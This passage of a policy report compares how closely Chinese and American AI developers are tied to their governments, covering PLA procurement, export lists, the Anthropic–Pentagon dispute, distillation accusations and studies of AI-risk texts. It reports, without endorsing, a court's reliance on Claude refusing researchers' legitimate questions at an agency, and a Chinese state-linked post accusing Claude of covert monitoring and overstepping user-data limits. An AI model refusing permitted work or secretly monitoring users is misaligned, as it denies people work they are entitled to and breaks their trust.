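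Limits on leaving China are stronger evidence of close ties, because they show officials treating private companies' staff as a national asset. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with export control and investment rules. Travel limits also obstruct joint safety research, since a Chinese engineer who cannot travel cannot work in a shared laboratory abroad.

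### What the Chinese military buys

McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 award notices that the PLA published for AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. According to CSET, 1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors".

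State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still lead. But Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* reports that nontraditional vendors make up close to three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners and won 764 contracts, about three each. Defense One (2025) describes these vendors as small firms, mostly founded after 2010, that sell commercial technology with military applications and do not report state ownership. One of them, JOUAV, markets vertical-takeoff drones, which a crew without military training could fly from a fishing boat, and software that combines data from thermal sensors.

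The detailed analysis excludes the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, which make up 78% of all winners. Counting contracts gives a small software order the same weight as a large weapons programme. The finding that the companies have no state ownership relies on what they report about themselves.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy, and finds them strikingly explicit about space, cyber and psychological operations. Most have fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. CSET suggests that the PLA probably gives this much detail to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. An earlier CSET review, *Harnessed Lightning*, found that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA acquire off-the-shelf technology from private Chinese companies and from sources outside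 China.

All this is good evidence that private Chinese firms sell AI to the armed forces, but weaker evidence about the companies that build frontier models, since JOUAV is a very different business from DeepSeek. The documents on frontier developers are newer and thinner. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports military requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 that call for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and identifies defence companies that won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. Reuters reviewed the tenders but could not verify all of them, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions (Taipei Times, 2025).

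A tender can name DeepSeek even if the company took no part in it, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and a defence contractor can download and build on them without asking. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had built a military tool on Llama, whose weights Meta had also published, and few people would infer from this that Meta works for the PLA. To show a tie between DeepSeek and the PLA, an analyst would need a contract that DeepSeek signed or evidence that its engineers adapted a model for the military.

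### American lists of Chinese AI companies

The US government records its view of these ties in two lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organisations it names. The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, identifies "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The law's definition includes contributors to military-civil fusion, so a firm can be listed without making weapons. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to contract directly with firms on the 1260H list.

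| Organisation | List and date | Stated ground | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Entity List, October 2019 | Role in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang | Denied or protested |
| Zhipu AI | Entity List, January 2025 | Advanced AI research that aids military modernisation | Said the decision had no factual basis |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List, March 2025 | Development of large AI models for military purposes | Said the decision had no factual basis |
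| Tencent | 1260H list, January 2025 | Chinese military company | Called the listing a mistake |

The 2019 listings were based on what the companies' products did to people in Xinjiang, which has little to do with whether a safety researcher's notes would reach the PLA. The 2025 listings do allege military use, but the published notices give a sentence or two of reasons and no evidence, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials hold strong secret intelligence or very little.

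In January 2021 the Pentagon labelled Xiaomi, a phone maker that now also develops large models, a military company. The Pentagon based this on an award that a state body had given Xiaomi's founder and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A federal judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the designation, and the Pentagon soon dropped it. In 2026 an appeals court found only procedural errors in the listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors on the 1260H list, and left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered it. Xiaomi's case shows that an official label can rest on very weak evidence, though neither case clears the firms on the other lists.

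### American contracts, officers and intelligence users

American developers' ties to their military are easier to document, and in some ways closer. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws mostly on undisputed facts.

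According to the order, US intelligence and defence agencies have also used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos around April 2026.

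In June 2025 the US Army Reserve also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to serve as part-time technology advisers. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. If Alibaba's chief technology officer held the same rank in the PLA reserve, American officials would almost certainly cite it as proof of military-civil fusion.

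A newer link is Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative on future military technology that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth commissioned on 30 September 2026. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, is one of its three co-leaders. Watchdog groups sued over its closed meetings. On 23 November a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. She ordered the Pentagon and its contractor to preserve their records.

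### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began with a contract clause. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the department used the model.

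In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, extending the demand beyond Anthropic.

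Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

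Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

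Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Those who filed briefs supporting it included employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In early rulings, a California judge suspended one designation, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported the refusal to Chinese readers. After that ruling, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

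The final rulings differed too. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude mid-operation, but it dropped that argument because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

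In September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude in training, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse necessary work. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as holding that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had found an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention innocuous because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem. The dissenting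 judge thought that the second statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

The courts could reach opposite results without contradicting each other because the statutes define the risk differently (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
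| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2–1) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; request for rehearing pending |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that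 the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

The America First Policy Institute makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It contends that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That would justify choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

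The dispute gives Chinese officials mixed evidence about whether Anthropic answers to Washington. The company refused a direct demand from the secretary of war, accepted serious consequences and won in one court, which does not fit the view that it is an instrument of the state. But the refusal covered little that concerns China. One of the two prohibitions protected Americans from surveillance, while Anthropic had permitted foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations all along. The other would matter in a war with China, but Anthropic defended it largely by arguing that the technology was not yet reliable.

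The refusal did not deprive the state of much, either. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government also kept talking to Anthropic, and by 17 April Amodei and White House officials were discussing how to collaborate on Mythos. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude, so it could not honestly assure a foreign partner about even the permitted uses.

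### Federal review before a model's release

While the courts considered what the Pentagon could demand of a supplier, the White House was taking a larger part in deciding when new models are released. The 30-day review under the executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary, but since the export controls on Anthropic's newest models that month, developers deciding whether to take part have to consider that the government can also use compulsory powers.

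On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

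Each step can make American promises more credible, since a government that sees a model before release can at least warn a foreign counterpart about it. The choice of Clayton works against this, because the official in charge of the American intelligence agencies now also leads the body that deals with the most capable civilian models. A Chinese official might assume that early access to a model with strong hacking abilities also lets an intelligence agency use the flaws the model finds before anyone can repair them. A civilian office such as CAISI would attract less suspicion, although it is also part of the government.

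China's review is compulsory but, unlike the American one, mainly concerns content. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so a dangerous model inside a laboratory could go unreviewed, as it could under the voluntary American system.

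### The two countries channel by channel

| Channel | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Broad duty to assist intelligence work; little prospect of a successful challenge in court | Export controls, data orders and the Defense Production Act; companies sue and sometimes win |
| Ownership | City funds in Zhipu; a 1% stake with a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel |
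| Contracts | Many small suppliers; tenders for tools built on DeepSeek and Alibaba models | Agreements of up to $200 million each with four frontier developers |
| Personnel | Party branches in firms; reported travel limits for AI staff | Executives in the Army Reserve; Musk as co-leader of a Pentagon panel |
| Supervision | Compulsory filing and assessment of public services | Voluntary review of up to 30 days; voluntary accord |
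| Informal pressure | Reported advice to avoid the United States | Public attacks and an ultimatum to Anthropic |

American frontier developers appear closer to their armed forces than Chinese developers are to theirs when only the contracts and personnel rows are considered, but the law and supervision rows alone make Chinese developers appear far more firmly under state control. Officials in each country tend to cite the rows that look worst for the other side.

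The table also compares different kinds of evidence. The American contracts are signed agreements with developers, while a Chinese tender may be linked to a developer only by a model that anyone can download. Frontier developers in China could have similar agreements with the PLA that neither side has published.

### Informal pressure, refusals and secret work

Public records show formal powers and purchases much better than the daily use of influence. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the emails would have stayed private, and outsiders would have seen only an ordinary contract renewal. The public knows about the pressure because the company resisted and then sued. Other developers may have accepted "any lawful use" willingly or after similar threats, and their contracts would look the same either way.

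Refusals can also remain secret for years. In 2007 Yahoo refused an order to help the US government with warrantless surveillance, and it lost in a secret court the next year. In 2014 a court unsealed the files, which showed that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day. Until then, a foreign observer could not have distinguished Yahoo from a company that complied at once.

Chinese companies also resist their government, but there is less public record of it. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit-scoring company. The following year, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its co-founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Outsiders still disagree about whether the speech or the financial risks prompted the decision. Ant did not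 sue the regulators, so no judge ordered them to produce their emails. An American official who finds no record of DeepSeek refusing the PLA should therefore not treat the lack of a record as evidence that the company obeys.

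## Public statements: what each side says about the other's AI companies

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of perceived ties, but a speaker may be spreading propaganda, lobbying or preparing for a negotiation. American speakers mostly say that the Chinese state controls China's AI companies or can force them to help. Chinese speakers say the same about the American government and its companies, but many also make the opposite charge, that American companies use their government to hold back competitors.

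### Chinese commentary on Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use gave Chinese writers a clear case of state pressure on a company. The Atlantic Council analysed articles about it from Chinese social media and from official and semi-official outlets. Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by presenting AI as vital to national security. Amodei had also compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The commentators argued that a company that describes its technology this way strengthens the state's claim to control it.

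Others concluded that a company can choose whether to work for the military but cannot dictate how the military uses what it buys. Some argued that state priorities always override company ethics, and cited as proof Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising to pause training whenever its models reached certain danger thresholds. The example is weak because the promise concerned Anthropic's own training, not military use.

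Chinese analysts also applied the American complaint about China's National Intelligence Law to the United States, asking how far anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it too. This is a fair question about legal powers, but it leaves out that Anthropic can fight the government in court.

The Atlantic Council warns that Beijing benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic. Its analysis does not report how many articles it covers or how they were chosen, so it shows which arguments circulate in China but not how common they are.

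Some Chinese writers thought Anthropic was acting on its own convictions. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates a column from Guancha, a nationalist news site, which argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands. According to the column, this is why Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions" and can accuse Chinese companies while also refusing the US military. A nationalist site has little to gain from defending Anthropic, so this column is better evidence of sincere opinion than another article about American chaos would be.

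According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers believe their own country settled years ago that no commercial developer there could expect to set limits on military use. That belief may partly explain why they expected the Pentagon to win. It also supports what Americans say about Chinese companies, although it is not a record of what those companies have done.

### American companies as lobbyists

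In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, urging Washington to tighten controls on chips, restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models and promote American AI abroad. Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry, treated the paper as a sales strategy in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). It reported that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more than DeepSeek's and concluded that the company wanted political help against cheaper rivals.

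American reporting supports part of this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have invoked China to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. But American companies disagree about policy. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter chip controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia has called the controls "misguided".

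A semi-official Chinese statement about AI talks also charged that companies set American policy. On 30 August 2026, as the two governments prepared for a summit, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account has ties to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the post accused Anthropic's Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data. The post described American proposals for AI "control" as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

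The post also said that, before any substantive discussion, the United States must prove that its companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and all participants must jointly decide what counts as a real security threat and what is merely technological competition. It said the US government had "repeatedly retreated" from its duty to guard safety boundaries.

These conditions fit the theory that a government with little control over its companies makes a poor partner. If Beijing believed that Washington already controlled Anthropic, it would not need proof that American rules bind the company. But the post may have been only an opening position for negotiation. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue, a few days before American developers signed even a voluntary accord on outside audits, so Beijing evidently did not treat the audit demand as a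 strict condition for agreeing to talk.

### Reported official worry about Mythos

Bloomberg reported in August 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials see Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Standard and The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

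The worry has a technical basis. The Next Web cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working code to exploit software flaws on its first attempt more than 83% of the time. An official could fear such a model even if its developer were independent of government, because a government might buy it or a criminal might steal it.

The complaint about access fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic is simply an arm of the US government. An official who believed that would hardly expect Anthropic to share its best hacking model, or want to run the model on Chinese networks. The complaint makes more sense if officials think the company has some choice, or if they want to find flaws in Chinese software before someone else does. It may also have been meant to put Washington on the defensive before the summit.

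The report is somewhat more believable because a private admission of fear undercuts China's public message in 2026, which was that its open, inexpensive models made American restrictions pointless. Still, unnamed sources can have their own reasons to talk to reporters.

### American claims about DeepSeek and Alibaba

American officials have made several claims about DeepSeek's links to the Chinese state. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published in April 2025 by the House of Representatives' select committee on China, alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company and manipulated answers to suit the Communist Party. Two months later, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations.

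These allegations imply different kinds of ties to the state. A company that censors answers may only be obeying a law that applies to every Chinese chatbot, whereas one that willingly supports intelligence work would be a partner of the state. Anyone can check for censorship by asking the chatbot about Tiananmen Square, but the State Department official gave the public much less to check about the alleged intelligence work.

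In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the claims nonsense, and the newspaper could not verify them. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Washington "keeps overstretching the concept of national security" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War's Inclusion*).

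American companies make similar claims. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said that China uses military-civil fusion to channel commercial AI models into military and intelligence use. He also told the senators that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first", and urged the government to bring the best work of every American frontier developer to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

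Chhabra would presumably say that American companies choose to help their government while Chinese companies have no choice. That distinction matters a great deal to the companies, but less to a Chinese official who wants to know whether an American developer's technology will reach the US military, since Chhabra says it should.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic announced a ban on Chinese-controlled customers anywhere in the world. It already refused to sell within China, but Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region.

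Anthropic's main stated reason for the ban is that companies under Chinese control can be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would find it difficult to refuse, whatever their staff want. This argument is about the state's power over a company, so the ban covers a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore even if nobody there has ever worked with the military.

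The ban is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than most statements because it cost the company money. RTÉ reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times it would reduce revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars". But Anthropic also justified the ban on competitive grounds, saying that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models. The ban was also useful in Washington, where Chhabra told senators three months later that no other frontier developer had gone as far.

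Asked about the ban, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposed the politicisation of technology. Science and Technology Daily (2025) was blunter, saying that the accusation that foreign organisations use American technology to serve their military and intelligence sectors was false. Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" also offended at least one of its employees, the physicist Yao Shunyu, who cited it when he left for Google DeepMind, according to the newsletter asiabits.

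### The dispute over distillation

Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is a common way to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. It began soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

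The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
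| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |

DeepSeek, which American officials mention most, accounts for about 1% of the total. Anthropic said it traced some accounts to particular researchers through data attached to the accounts' requests. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

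This evidence is about companies, and most of it would look the same if the Chinese state were not involved. A start-up short of chips has a commercial reason to copy a stronger model. The clearest link to the state is that DeepSeek reportedly used Claude to write acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. That suggests the company was trying to comply with censorship rules, which is a real tie to the state but very different from military work.

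Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and described some of them as "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". It did not say which ones or give evidence of that control. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused laboratories had yet responded publicly, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had not answered a later accusation from Anthropic.

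The US government then made the same accusation. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted whether distilled models would keep their abilities as detection improved. In July Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after Moonshot released its new model.

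On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", Associated Press (2026) reported. CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

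Chinese officials almost certainly knew about the issue after Anthropic's public accusation in February, but that doesn't mean the government ordered the companies' conduct. The scale of the conduct is also weak evidence of a government policy, since six competing companies might adopt the same shortcut without instruction. The agencies may have secret intelligence that supports a stronger claim.

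China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the sanctions threat in July. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it said that the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also noted that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models. By using this argument, the ministry implicitly accepted that American companies sometimes oppose their own government.

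China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral and common technique in its longer reply to the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It accused Washington of tying certain companies' interests to national security and of using security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. It also complained that some American developers impose unfair geographic restrictions on users. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI risks.

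The ministry did not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Distillation can be a normal technique and still break a contract if a company uses false identities to do it. But a contract dispute does not usually bring in three national security agencies, and their involvement made it easier for Beijing to argue that American developers and the state work as one.

ChinaTalk quotes another Guancha column that reacted to Anthropic's evidence with alarm, because it showed that the company could identify individual Chinese researchers from their use of Claude. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities". Most companies would report suspected fraud, but doing so also confirms that an American developer may pass information about Chinese users to its government.

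### People who reject the simple picture

Several American specialists on China object to treating the country and its companies as a single actor. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that China is a "complex and pluralistic society" with competing interests. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace worries that the idea of a race leads policymakers to rely on an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants from AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led effort to build artificial general intelligence would require.

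Sacks and Sheehan mainly dispute the idea of a national race. They do not claim that a Chinese developer could refuse an intelligence request. Someone could accept all their points and still keep sensitive research away from DeepSeek.

In China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that punishing firms for keeping safety limits encourages the rest of the industry to put contracts first, according to Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. He assumes that American companies had real limits to defend. Like the Guancha column, his criticism shows that Chinese writers can criticise Washington without describing Anthropic as its tool. These examples do not show how many people agree.

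Official rhetoric in one country can weaken the people who favour cooperation in the other. Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, though that is only one person's account.

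### What two studies of texts found

Two studies compared what people and institutions in the two countries say about AI risk. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements in which senior scientists, officials and company leaders acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. For the Chinese material, they searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added words such as "existential risk" and "alignment".

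Chinese and American texts describe similar fears about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese technical standard told companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In the United States, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told senators that AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. The largest difference was that Chinese texts also treated politically forbidden content as a safety risk.

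Wasil and Durgin say that their collection is not systematic or comprehensive. They looked for people who acknowledged the risks, so readers cannot tell from the quotations whether such people are typical. The study also predates Mythos and most of the accusations about distillation.

Siddiqui and colleagues, who found broad agreement on risks, used a more structured method. They marked 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each one discussed. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed in each category and settled their differences by discussion, but the study did not calculate a formal measure of their consistency. Thirty of the documents were Chinese and only 14 were American, and just three of the American ones came from companies.

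The details show how much disagreement a finding of moderate agreement can hide:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** American documents ask whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.
- **Outside audits.** American documents value independent auditors. Chinese documents treat an outside evaluator as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves.
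- **Disclosure.** The two countries agree only weakly on what companies should have to reveal, although joint safety work would depend on it.

These documents were published mainly for domestic audiences. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations to keep that focus, which reduces the risk of mistaking diplomatic courtesy for policy. Companies may still write what regulators want to hear in their white papers.

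### Why agreement on risk leaves the suspicion in place

Neither study was designed to measure suspicion of companies. Siddiqui and colleagues recorded worries about bias, reliability, cybersecurity and other failings of AI systems, but had no category for state control of a developer. The United States and China could agree on every item in the researchers' list and still disagree about whether the Chinese military controls DeepSeek.

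Agreement that a technology is dangerous can increase suspicion. If both governments believe AI models can break into power grids, each has more reason to care who controls the other's models. The American documents in the study include specific worries about helping "countries of concern" improve their cyber capabilities. The more seriously officials in Beijing take Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, the more threatening they find the US government's access to a model they cannot use.

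The two sides also use the word "safety" for different things. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial US–China exchanges, says that Americans concentrate on catastrophic risks and loss of control, while Chinese participants talk more about existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese participants ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it has no general federal law on AI. They argue that if it truly feared frontier AI, it would restrain its own companies first.

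American experts reply that existing consumer and state laws cover AI, and that a disaster caused by an American model would soon reach China. The second point is a good reason for China to cooperate, but Chinese officials still would not know what will happen to information their companies share.

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese frontier developers. Any inspection of a model's internal workings would probably be unacceptable to them. They may agree with American experts that powerful models need testing for dangerous abilities, but they object to American testers because they do not believe the results would stay with the testers.

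## Surveys, experiments and collaboration data

No published study appears to have measured how close people think a foreign AI company is to its government and then asked whether they would cooperate with it on AI risk. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same Chinese laboratory to all participants, tell a random half that it has a contract with the Chinese military, and ask which joint safety projects they would approve. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on AI agreements, research on Chinese investment, opinion polls and counts of scientific papers.

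### Experiments on AI agreements

The closest experiment is by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two proposals for governing AI whose features varied at random. The proposals differed in how many countries took part, how the rules would be enforced, which problem they addressed, and who led the drafting (the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together). Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one made people more or less likely to choose a proposal.

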